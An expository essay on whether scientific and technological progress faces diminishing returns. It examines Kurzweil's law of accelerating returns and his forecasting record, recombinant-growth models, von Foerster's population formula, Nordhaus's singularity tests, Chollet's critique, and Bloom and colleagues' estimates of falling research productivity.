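The first is life expectancy. For each of about 170 years, he used women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest. This record rose almost linearly, by 2.4 years per decade, and passed every biological limit that forecasters had proposed. Health care spending grew roughly exponentially for at least the last half-century of the period. If equal gains in life expectancy require equal percentage increases in spending, life expectancy grows with the logarithm of spending, as the number of first-rate findings does in Rescher's law.

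Health spending, however, is a poor measure of research effort, because most of it pays for treating patients and part of its growth comes from richer societies choosing to buy more care. Gros notes that the early gains came from simple hygiene. His spending data also cover only the later part of the 170 years, so they cannot show that the logarithmic relation held throughout.

The second case is weather forecasting since the 1950s. Gros defined the error of a forecast as its distance from a perfect reliability score. In German data, the error halved about every ten years for one-day forecasts and about every forty years for seven-day forecasts. Computing power doubled every year and a half over the same decades. Gros combined these rates and found that accuracy grew in proportion to computing power raised to the exponent 0.15 for one-day forecasts and 0.0375 for seven-day forecasts. By those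 figures, halving the error takes about 100 times as much computing for a one-day forecast and about 100 million times as much for a seven-day forecast.

Gros generalised this to the formula progress ∝ (resources)^α, where α is below one and falls towards zero as the task becomes more complex. He called this fall in α a "complexity barrier". The barrier is soft because people can always push it back by using more resources.

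The weather case supports his formula only if we measure resources in calculations. Computing became exponentially cheaper, so weather services did not spend ten billion times as much on computers over fifty years. For a service with a fixed computer budget, the error kept halving at regular intervals, so diminishing returns to computing did not mean diminishing returns to money. Better models and satellite data also reduced the error, but Gros's calculation leaves them out. Forecasting looks like a field in which the next level of instruments became affordable about as fast as researchers needed it, which Rescher's picture allows for but gives no reason to expect.

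Gros also recommended that funders support many small and medium projects instead of a few large ones. If results grow with the square root of funding, one project with 100 units yields 10, while four projects with 25 units each yield 5 each, or 20 in total. His curves, however, describe whole fields over decades, not single projects. If the results of separate projects added up this way, a field could avoid diminishing returns by starting more of them. But projects overlap, and some discoveries need one large machine, as Gros accepts for the Higgs boson.

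### Recombination

The economist Martin Weitzman suggested why ideas might become more plentiful as people use them. In "Recombinant Growth" (1998), he modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. With A ideas, there are A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas.

Suppose we start with four ideas and every pair produces a new one. The six pairs give us ten ideas. Those ten form 39 untried pairs, which bring the total to 49, and the next round brings it to 1,180. The total would eventually exceed any exponential, even if only a fixed share of the pairs were useful. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit is our capacity to turn possible ideas into working ones, which takes people and money. Even with an endless supply of combinations, growth in his model settles at a rate that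 depends on how much a society invests in developing them.

His argument assumes that the share of useful combinations doesn't fall too quickly as the number of combinations rises. It also fits technology better than pure science. Horgan could accept that engineers will combine known principles forever and still deny that anyone will find new principles as deep as the old ones.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones later dropped the assumption that useful combinations stay common. In "Recipes and Economic Growth" (2023), people combine ingredients into recipes, and only the best recipe found so far matters. N ingredients allow 2^N recipes, because each ingredient is either in or out.

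Suppose each extra point of quality halves the share of recipes that reach it. The best of 1,000 recipes then scores about 10, the best of a million about 20 and the best of a trillion about 40. The quality of the best recipe grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipes, which is Rescher's law with recipes in place of effort. But ten ingredients can be combined into about 1,000 recipes, twenty into a million and forty into a trillion, so doubling the ingredients doubles that quality. If the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year, the quality of the best recipe does too, and growth is exponential even though good ideas are exponentially rare.

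Jones's result depends on people being able to search the recipes. Just 300 ingredients can be combined into more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe, so researchers would need theories or other shortcuts that let them skip almost all of the recipes without missing the best. Recipe quality must also have no upper limit, because otherwise even a perfect search could only approach that limit. Finally, the number of ingredients must keep growing. In the simplest version of the model, each researcher adds a fixed number a year, so exponential growth requires an exponentially growing number of researchers. If the number of researchers levels off, the best recipe still improves by the same amount each year, but its percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

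## Do exponential trends point to a singularity?

In Jones's model, growth stays exponential only while the number of researchers grows exponentially, which cannot last. Ray Kurzweil thinks technology can avoid this limit because each generation of tools helps engineers build the next, a pattern he calls the law of accelerating returns. He uses it to predict human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in about 2045.

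### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil starts from a feedback loop in which better tools make the next tools quicker to design. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when Kurzweil restated the law for Edge's *What's Your Law?*, engineers were designing new computers on machines that worked out many of the details, and automated factories were building them. Better tools also attract more money, which speeds up progress further.

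Feedback alone would not be enough, because every technology has limits. Kurzweil accepts that each one follows an S-curve. His main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He expected it to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. But he argues that when one technology approaches its limit, another takes over, and the S-curves join into a single exponential.

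Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many calculations per second each delivered per $1,000. The machines used electromechanical parts, then relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, and performance per dollar kept climbing through every change. Moore's law describes only integrated circuits. An engineer who saw in 1950 that vacuum tubes could not get much smaller would have been wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving.

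Kurzweil has a good answer to the common objection that no exponential lasts, just as rabbits in a new habitat multiply only until they run out of food. He argued that technology's main resources are its own growing power and an ever-changing market for new ideas, and that growth does not use these up. He agreed that matter and energy limit computation but did not expect anyone to approach those limits this century.

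Kurzweil also extends the law from computing to technology in general, estimating that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years. If we count each decade at the rate reached by its end, the ten decades of this century run at 2, 4, 8 and eventually 1,024 times the rate of 2000. They add up to about 20,000 years of progress at the 2000 rate. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody can check the doubling time because overall progress has no unit of measurement.

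### The equations

The essay includes a simple model of computing in which V is computing power per unit of cost and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers.

- V = c₁ · W (computing power is proportional to knowledge)
- dW/dt = c₂ · V (knowledge grows in proportion to computing power)

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂ · W, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially: W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t).

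Kurzweil then adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially too: N = c₃ · e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to N · V, and the solution is W = W₀ · exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) · (e^(c₄t) − 1)]. This is a "double exponential", in which the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. (The formula at the end of the 2001 derivation is actually a slower kind of growth, because its exponent rises only with t². The appendix to his 2005 book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, corrects this.)

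A double exponential is still finite on every date. In the appendix, Kurzweil considers equations that reach infinity in a finite time, such as dW/dt = W², but rejects them because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy.

The model's result depends almost entirely on V = c₁ · W, which assumes that each new unit of knowledge adds as much computing power as the last. If computing power grew only with the square root of knowledge, knowledge would grow with the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before. If computing power grew faster than in proportion to knowledge, the model would reach infinity on some date. Exponential growth is the borderline between these cases. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because good innovations multiply one another's effects. They may, but the model has no term for innovations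 becoming harder to find, which would slow growth. The acceleration beyond exponential growth also comes entirely from spending on computers, which cannot outgrow the economy for long.

### Kurzweil's record

In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was now doubling every year. The doubling time would have fallen well below a year if that pattern had continued, but it lengthened. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil puts it at about sixteen months and says that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. The formula he fitted to the twentieth century implied a rise of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023.

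Kurzweil had also forecast that by 2023 $1,000 would buy 2×10^16 calculations per second, his estimate for one human brain. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he gave the latest figure as 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.35×10^14 for $1,000. Allowing for inflation, that is roughly a hundredth of what he forecast. The comparison is not exact, because the forecast assumed simple neural-network operations, which he thought would be much cheaper than ordinary ones, and the later figure may count a different kind of operation.

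The failure of the double exponential doesn't count against a plain exponential. Kurzweil's figures for 1939 and 2023 imply about 54 doublings in 84 years, or one every nineteen months, across several kinds of hardware. He now describes the trend as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which is what a plain exponential looks like.

That failure affects the date of the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of the argument in the 2005 book, explains how he arrived at 2045:

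1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second.
2. The world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers, so each year's new machines provide 10^26. This is his estimate for all human brains together.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone buys 10^26, so a year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil places the singularity at the third step. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough. A more serious problem is that 10^26 is almost forty doublings above the 2023 figure, which would take until about 2076 at one doubling every sixteen months.

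Kurzweil's 2024 book nevertheless keeps 2045 as the date by which people will have expanded their intelligence "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, a review of the book, finds his tone and expectations little changed in twenty years. It quotes him predicting cheap food from vertical farms and an end to housing shortages by the late 2020s. Those forecasts look much weaker than the ones about computing, because food and housing have no record of halving in price every sixteen months.

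Kurzweil's other predictions have had mixed results. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he wrote that computers would "disappear" by 2009 and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto our retinas, but neither happened. The 2001 essay also forecast that computers would read and understand documents on their own by the second decade of this century. Large language models did so only a few years late, which is impressive for a forecast made when speech recognition was still a novelty.

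### 2029 and the forecasts of late 2026

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 an AI will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text with a machine and a person and try to tell which is which. He told Science Friday that when experts discussed his forecast at a Stanford conference, they estimated on average that it would take a hundred years. By late 2026, several leading researchers expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2029 or sooner, though they define AGI differently.

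| Forecaster | What they expect | When | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | AI passes a strict Turing test | by 2029 | 1999, kept in 2024 |
| Shane Legg | "Minimal" AGI | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Gary Marcus | AI with all human cognitive abilities | not this decade | June 2026 |

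Legg and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that Legg's minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI, which could also produce new scientific theories or symphonies, would follow three to six years later. In September 2026 Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Inc. Russia reports that he raised this to 65% in November, amid a run of AI results in mathematics and physics. In one of them, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

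Hassabis sets a higher bar. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes his "Einstein Test", in which researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. His predicted date for AGI has quickly moved earlier. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he expected AGI in five to ten years as of December 2025, around 2030 as of May 2026, and in two to three years as of October.

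In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) sided with Hassabis's earlier view, stated in January, that AI was nowhere near as creative as the best human scientists. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes "nowhere near" hard to defend, but proving a famous conjecture is different from proposing a new theory of physics, which Hassabis's definition requires.

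Kurzweil's date looks far more plausible than it did in 1999, but Legg's forecast is not independent of it. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, Legg became interested in AGI in 2001 after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. Ten years later, he published his forecast for 2028.

Even if AGI arrives when Kurzweil predicted, his law would not fully explain it. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. A sixteen-month doubling time gives growth of only about 1.7 times a year, so most of the increase came from firms buying more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil's model includes growing spending, but as an outside assumption.

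### Choosing the milestones

Kurzweil also uses charts that go back to the beginning of life. In *The Singularity is Near*, he takes major events such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the computer, and plots how long ago each one happened against the time until the next. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line, and the time between events shrinks towards the present.

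People remember recent events in much more detail than distant ones, which can make history seem to speed up towards their own lifetime. If a historian lists one great event from a thousand years ago, one from a hundred and one from ten, the gaps shrink from 900 years to 90, whether the historian is writing in 1500 or 2000. Kurzweil answers that lists by many different people show the same pattern. This rules out one compiler's quirks as the cause, but nearly all the compilers lived in the twentieth century and would share the same bias.

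The physicist Theodore Modis combined thirteen such lists into 28 milestones, running from the big bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used them in the 2005 book. Modis assumed all the milestones were equally important and calculated the complexity each one added as one divided by the time until the next. An exponential and an S-curve fitted the results about equally well, except at the most recent point, where the exponential was too high. The two curves gave very different forecasts (Modis 2024, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*).

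| Next milestones | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The exponential forecast predicted five new milestones by 2021, each as important as the internet or nuclear energy, but Modis found none. The forecast fails even more clearly than he suggests. It is exponential in the number of milestones, not in calendar time, and each gap between milestones is a little under half the one before. Gaps that shrink this fast add up to a finite time, so the forecast implies infinitely many milestones by about 2022.

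Modis's exponential extrapolation implied five milestones before the end of 2021, arriving at an accelerating pace. Smartphones, gene editing and large language models could each reasonably count as one, but no sensible count matches the extrapolation. Kurzweil, however, did not base his 2045 date for the singularity on that extrapolation.

Modis's alternative is much weaker than his refutation. His S-curve has its midpoint at the 28th milestone, the last one in the data, and he concludes that change is now at its fastest and will soon slow down. Sandberg and colleagues found that fitted S-curves tend to put the turning point close to the time of the fit, whether or not growth is slowing. Here the bend depends heavily on the last gap. Modis dates his last three milestones to around 1900 (modern physics, radio, cars), 1950 (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and 1995 (the internet, the human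 genome), which leaves gaps of 50 and 45 years. If he had dated the last milestone to the personal computer, around 1977, the final gap would have been 27 years and the acceleration would have seemed to continue.

He also offers a physical reason, which is that complexity in a closed system rises and then falls. When someone stirs cream into coffee, the pattern starts simple, becomes intricate, and is simple again once the two have mixed. But the Earth is not a closed system, since it receives energy from the Sun, and the analogy gives no reason to put the peak near 2000 instead of a billion years later.

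Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy research centre, reached a more pessimistic result in 2005. He took about 7,200 important innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by the world's population. Innovation per head peaked in 1873. He estimated that the rate in 2005 was seven innovations a year per billion people, about the same as in 1600, and that it would fall to the level of the Dark Ages by 2024.

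Huebner's list may undercount recent innovations, the opposite weakness to Kurzweil's, because historians need time to recognise what mattered. Huebner also divides the number of innovations by population. The world had about twelve times as many people in 2005 as in 1600, so the same rate per person means twelve times as many innovations a year. His curve is evidence that innovation has not kept up with population, but the yearly total could still have risen. Most people born since 1873 also never had the chance to do research, so innovations per person are a poor guide to how productive researchers are.

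### A formula that became infinite on 13 November 2026

Population has far better data than milestones do, which makes it a fairer test of what a fitted curve can predict. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published the 1960 formula mentioned earlier in *Science*. They collected 24 estimates of the world's population over about 1,900 years and found that these fitted

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

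where t is the year. The typical error was only 7%. The formula divides by the time remaining until 2026.87, or 13 November 2026, so on that day it gives an infinite population.

They also proposed a mechanism for hyperbolic growth. Animals in a crowded habitat compete, which slows their population growth. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at growing food and overcoming danger, and would then grow faster. The growth rate of a population of size N is then proportional to about N², the simplest hyperbolic case.

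The table compares the formula with the actual population, using United Nations estimates in billions.

| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades, the formula's predictions looked too low. Stuart Umpleby, a former colleague of von Foerster's, keeps a list of follow-up papers that includes one from 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions for the 1970s and 1980s were more accurate than many demographers' predictions, and that the population began to fall behind the curve around 1993. The figure of 8.3 billion comes from HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*, which adds that the United Nations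 expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

The growth rate had stopped following the formula long before 1993. The formula requires the percentage growth rate to keep rising, but the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), says that the actual rate peaked in the early 1960s. By the mid-1970s it had dropped below the roughly 1.9% a year that the formula then required. The total population stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years only because it was already ahead. Sandberg dates the departure to 1970 because he looks at the change in the growth pattern, while others date it to the 1990s because they look at the total.

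The model failed because families chose to have fewer children as child survival improved, more women went to school, and contraception spread. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post on a physics website, suggests that the model needed a limit on resources. Such a limit would have stopped the curve, but scarcity was not the cause. Food became more plentiful, and birth rates fell furthest in rich countries. The birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level, close to the cut that von Foerster and his co-authors had thought necessary to keep the population constant.

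The essayist Scott Alexander, in a piece read on SSC Podcast (2019), describes a singularity that was cancelled when rising wealth stopped producing larger families. Until then, more people had more ideas, and those ideas made it possible to feed more people. Machines that do research could restart the loop, because their owners can spend wealth on more machines without waiting for the population to grow.

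### Nordhaus's economic tests

Signs of a singularity should appear in economic statistics well before it arrives. The Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for them in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021).

His central question is how easily computing can replace other things. Suppose computing improves by 50% a year and makes up 4% of the economy, while everything else improves by 1%. Overall growth is then about 3%. If firms and consumers replace other goods and labour with cheap computing until it makes up 40% of the economy, growth rises to more than 20%. But people may instead buy all the computing they want and spend what they save on housing, care and meals. If computing's share falls to 1%, growth drops to about 1.5%, even though computing still improves by 50% a year. Economists call this drag from slowly improving sectors Baumol's cost disease.

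Nordhaus derived seven tests from this reasoning, including whether productivity growth is accelerating, whether a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital, and whether information technology makes up a growing share of that capital. American data passed two of the seven, but those two trends were so slow that, if they continued, the singularity would be at least about a century away.

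These tests are much better than counting milestones, because statisticians collected the data for other purposes and nobody had to decide which inventions were important. But hyperbolic growth looks ordinary until shortly before it explodes, so a test for accelerating productivity may give little warning. A rising share for information technology should appear earlier, so it is the more useful sign. Nordhaus's data also stop before the AI investment boom of the 2020s, so his results don't rule out a later change.

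### The complexity brake

In "The Singularity Isn't Near" (2011), Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves granted that hardware might keep improving but argued that human-level AI also needs software, which depends on understanding intelligence. The more scientists learn about a complicated natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". In neuroscience, for example, each advance tends to reveal new kinds of cells, connections and chemical signals that theories of the brain must cover. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

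In a reply published a week later, Kurzweil argued that the brain's design must be much simpler than the brain itself, because the genome that specifies it is small. In 2001 he had estimated the compressed genome at about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. He also denied that software improves slowly. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became 43 million times faster at solving one industrial planning problem, with faster processors accounting for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

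The genome argument is weak because a short set of instructions can produce something very hard to understand, and because the genome works only inside a cell that already contains the machinery to carry out its instructions. The algorithm example is better. It shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but it covers only one well-defined problem, so it doesn't establish that this usually happens.

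Events since then have supported Kurzweil's timing more than his reasoning. Both sides expected human-level software to depend on a much deeper understanding of the brain, and Kurzweil thought that tiny robots in the bloodstream would be scanning it from inside by about 2030. Engineers instead got around the brake by training large neural networks on huge amounts of text, without understanding in detail how either the brain or the finished networks work. This approach is less helpful to scientists whose aim is to understand something.

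### Exponential effort and linear progress

*The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) makes the most direct objection to Kurzweil's charts. François Chollet accepts that resources for science have grown exponentially and that each discovery makes later ones easier, but he says progress has been roughly linear. By his account, physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940, despite far more physicists. Computers became about a million times faster after 1960, but our knowledge of algorithms became only a few times broader. He concludes that discoveries get harder at a rate that cancels out the exponential growth in effort.

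To support this, he simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another with 100 units of effort each, and each chose the remaining discoveries that gave the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

The simulation supports diminishing returns but not linear progress. Chollet describes the fall as exponential, but an exponential decline would have a constant ratio, and here the second researcher gets 39% as much as the first while the third gets 79% as much as the second. The totals, 801, 1,111 and 1,357, are close to 801 times the square roots of 1, 2 and 3. This is because, with his uniform random numbers, total impact grows with the square root of total effort until about two thirds of the field's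 impact is gone, after which the field runs out. Before that point, quadrupling effort doubles the total, so exponentially growing effort produces exponential progress at half the rate.

A true exponential decline would not give linear progress either, because the total would have a ceiling, as in the earlier examples of halving output. Adding researchers exponentially would only bring the field to that ceiling sooner. Exponential effort does give linear progress under Rescher's law. Chollet may be right that science works this way, but his model doesn't establish it. He admits he used random numbers because he had no data, and he asks readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

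He anticipated the reply that new fields open up all the time. He argued that new fields are also discoveries from a finite pool and get harder to find in the same way. This makes the argument consistent, but it again assumes what the first simulation failed to produce. He applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself and concluded that its progress would eventually stall.

Chollet and Kurzweil may also disagree less than they think. If scientific understanding advances by one step each time computing power doubles, exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in understanding, and Chollet is right about science and Kurzweil about computing. But then Kurzweil cannot use the growth of computing to measure the growth of science.

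### What a long trend can establish

The computing record is good evidence about the near future. After more than fifty doublings across several technologies, a sudden stop seems unlikely, and forecasts that assume a few more doublings will usually be more accurate than forecasts that assume none. The record also shows that progress need not end when a particular device reaches its limit.

Past exponential growth is weak evidence about 2045. Von Foerster's formula for world population fitted some 1,900 years of data and failed within a few decades, so a trend with a long record can still fail when the forces behind it change. The most useful warning came from birth rates, which were falling while the population was still ahead of the curve. Demographers could recognize that warning because they knew that growth depended on how many children families had. Someone who only compared the population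 with the curve would have noticed the slowdown about twenty years later.

The same caution applies to AI "scaling laws", the measured relationships between a model's performance and the computation and data used to train it. As Marcus argues in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, they are empirical observations, like Moore's law, rather than properties of the universe. They aren't necessarily about to fail, but we can't tell from their past success how far they extend. To judge that, we need to know what has kept them going.

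Chip makers have kept Moore's law going by employing many times more researchers than they did in the early 1970s, an increase that the straight line on the chart doesn't show. Kurzweil attributes the exponential trend in computing to technology driving its own improvement, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a steady research effort would then have been enough to keep the doubling time steady.

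## Is each researcher producing less technological progress?

By 2014, it took more than 18 times as many researchers to double the number of transistors on a chip as it had in the early 1970s. This estimate comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which also measured research productivity in farming, medicine, individual firms and the whole American economy, and found it falling almost everywhere. Its critics disagree about how to measure the resulting progress, but they rarely deny that research effort has grown enormously.

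### The idea production function

Economists describe research with an equation called the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of a field of corn, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that scales the rate of progress. The two exponents describe how that rate depends on research effort and on the level of technology already reached.

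- **λ (duplication)** expresses how well researchers can work in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling the effort raises the speed by only 68%, perhaps because some teams repeat one another's work.
- **β (difficulty of new ideas)** expresses how quickly further progress becomes harder as the technology advances. If β is zero, it doesn't become harder at all.

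Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). Bloom and his co-authors assume in their main results that λ is 1. Dividing the growth rate by R then gives research productivity:

research productivity = δ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, research productivity never changes, and a fixed number of researchers can keep improving a technology at the same percentage rate forever. Paul Romer made this assumption in his 1990 model of economic growth, and many economists followed him. If β is above zero, research productivity falls as the technology improves.

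For the growth rate to stay constant when β is above zero, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. This happens when

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

If research effort stops growing, the percentage growth rate falls towards zero, as in Jones's recipe model.

### How to count researchers and progress

Bloom and colleagues describe their method in a 2017 working paper, which is also the source of the detailed figures below. They could not just count researchers, because firms mostly report what they spend. Instead, they divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The result is the "effective number of researchers", the number that the money could have hired.

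"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures progress across the whole American economy by the growth of total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, the effective number of researchers rose by a factor of 23, while total factor productivity growth slowed to a little over half its earlier rate. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41. Most of the fall comes from the increase in researchers, and slower growth contributes less than a factor of two. At this rate, research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

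The table gives the results for each case. A range means the economists used more than one measure of effort or progress. They did not estimate β for medicine, where they measured progress as drugs approved or years of life saved rather than as a growth rate.

| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 |
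| Corn | 1969–2009 | 6.2% to 9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 4.4% to 7.3% | 3.8 to 6.3 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 3.3% to 6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 3.4% fall to 1.3% rise | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 3.5% | – |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 0.6% to 5.1% | – |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 6.8% to 10.1% | – |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 3.7% to 7.2% | – |
| Listed US firms | three decades | 4.5% to 14.5% | 0.9 to 1.8 |

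Cotton is the one exception. On the broader of two counts of cotton research, productivity rose slightly.

### The chip calculation

Over 43 years, the number of transistors on a chip grew 35% a year, compounded continuously, which doubled it about every two years. Research effort grew about eighteenfold while that growth rate hardly changed, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year.

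According to the formula, research productivity falls at β times the growth rate of A, so β for chips is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. As a check, a β of 0.2 means that each doubling of the transistor count multiplies research productivity by 2^(−0.2), or 0.87. After the roughly 21.5 doublings that chips went through, research productivity would be about a twentieth of its starting level. The measured figure is an eighteenth, and the difference comes from rounding β up to 0.2.

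The same calculation for the whole economy gives a much higher β, because total factor productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year while research productivity fell by about 5%. If β is 3.4, doubling total factor productivity cuts research productivity by more than 90%.

The productivity of chip research fell quickly because the technology doubled so many times, although each doubling made new ideas harder to find by an unusually small amount. Bloom and colleagues suggest that firms kept hiring researchers despite this fall because almost every industry wanted better chips.

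The transistor count is also a generous measure of progress. The blog Nintil points out that it kept rising exponentially while growth in other measures, such as the speed of a single task, slowed. Using one of those would show a steeper fall in research productivity. Nintil also raises the harder question of which companies' R&D to include, since firms such as ASML make the machines that chip makers use.

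### Medicine and firms

The economists compared the number of new drugs that American regulators approved each year with the drug industry's R&D spending. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose ninefold and research productivity fell by a factor of five. Productivity had fallen by a factor of eleven by 2007 but then partly recovered.

Counting approvals treats every drug as equally important, so "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also looks at deaths from cancer and heart disease. It estimates the years of life saved by multiplying the share of deaths due to a disease by the years lost per death and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. It measures research effort by counting either all scientific papers on the disease or only those reporting clinical trials. For cancer, the years of life saved per 100,000 people fell from more than eight per published clinical trial in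 1985 to just over one in 2006.

Papers are a poor measure of effort, however, because researchers can publish more of them without doing more research. For all cancers together, research productivity fell by a factor of 4.8 if we count trials but only by a factor of 1.2 if we count all papers. For both cancer categories, productivity rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder to find.

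Bloom and colleagues studied listed American companies that reported R&D spending, and measured progress by growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. Among 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research effort rose by a factor of 3.8 and research productivity, measured by sales growth, fell by a factor of 9.2. Research productivity rose at about 12% of the firms.

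This is the weakest of the cases. Sales growth slowed by a factor of about 2.4 in this sample, but successful young firms usually grow more slowly as they get bigger, whether or not their researchers have run short of ideas. The economists also left out decades in which a firm shrank, although research productivity still fell sharply when they relaxed this rule.

### Percentages or equal steps?

All of these results depend on what counts as a constant amount of progress. In most of the cases, Bloom and colleagues define an idea as an improvement of a fixed percentage in a technology. Under this definition, if a technology improves by the same absolute amount each year and the number of researchers stays constant, their productivity is falling. Bloom and colleagues admit that they chose the definition for convenience and that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder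 to achieve?"

For chips, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 if progress is measured as percentage growth, but rose about 64,000-fold if it is measured as the number of transistors added per chip each year. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculated in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the number of transistors per chip was rising about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, while the number of researchers had grown 18-fold. The economist Brad DeLong similarly questioned, in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

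Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, has a good answer for chips. If a researcher finds a material that makes transistors 5% smaller in one dimension, about 5% more of them fit on a chip, whether it held a hundred before or a million. The discovery adds five transistors in the first case and 50,000 in the second, but it would be odd to say that the researcher was 10,000 times as productive in the second case.

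That argument depends on how chips work, so it doesn't necessarily apply to corn or cancer. Outside chips, though, the choice of yardstick matters much less than the dispute suggests. With λ = 1, the idea production function gives absolute progress per researcher as δ · A^(1−β), which rises with A if β is below 1 and falls if β is above 1. In the table, the estimated β is below 1 only for chips, for cotton on the broad count and for one measure of firm growth. In the other cases with an estimate of β, each researcher produces less by either yardstick.

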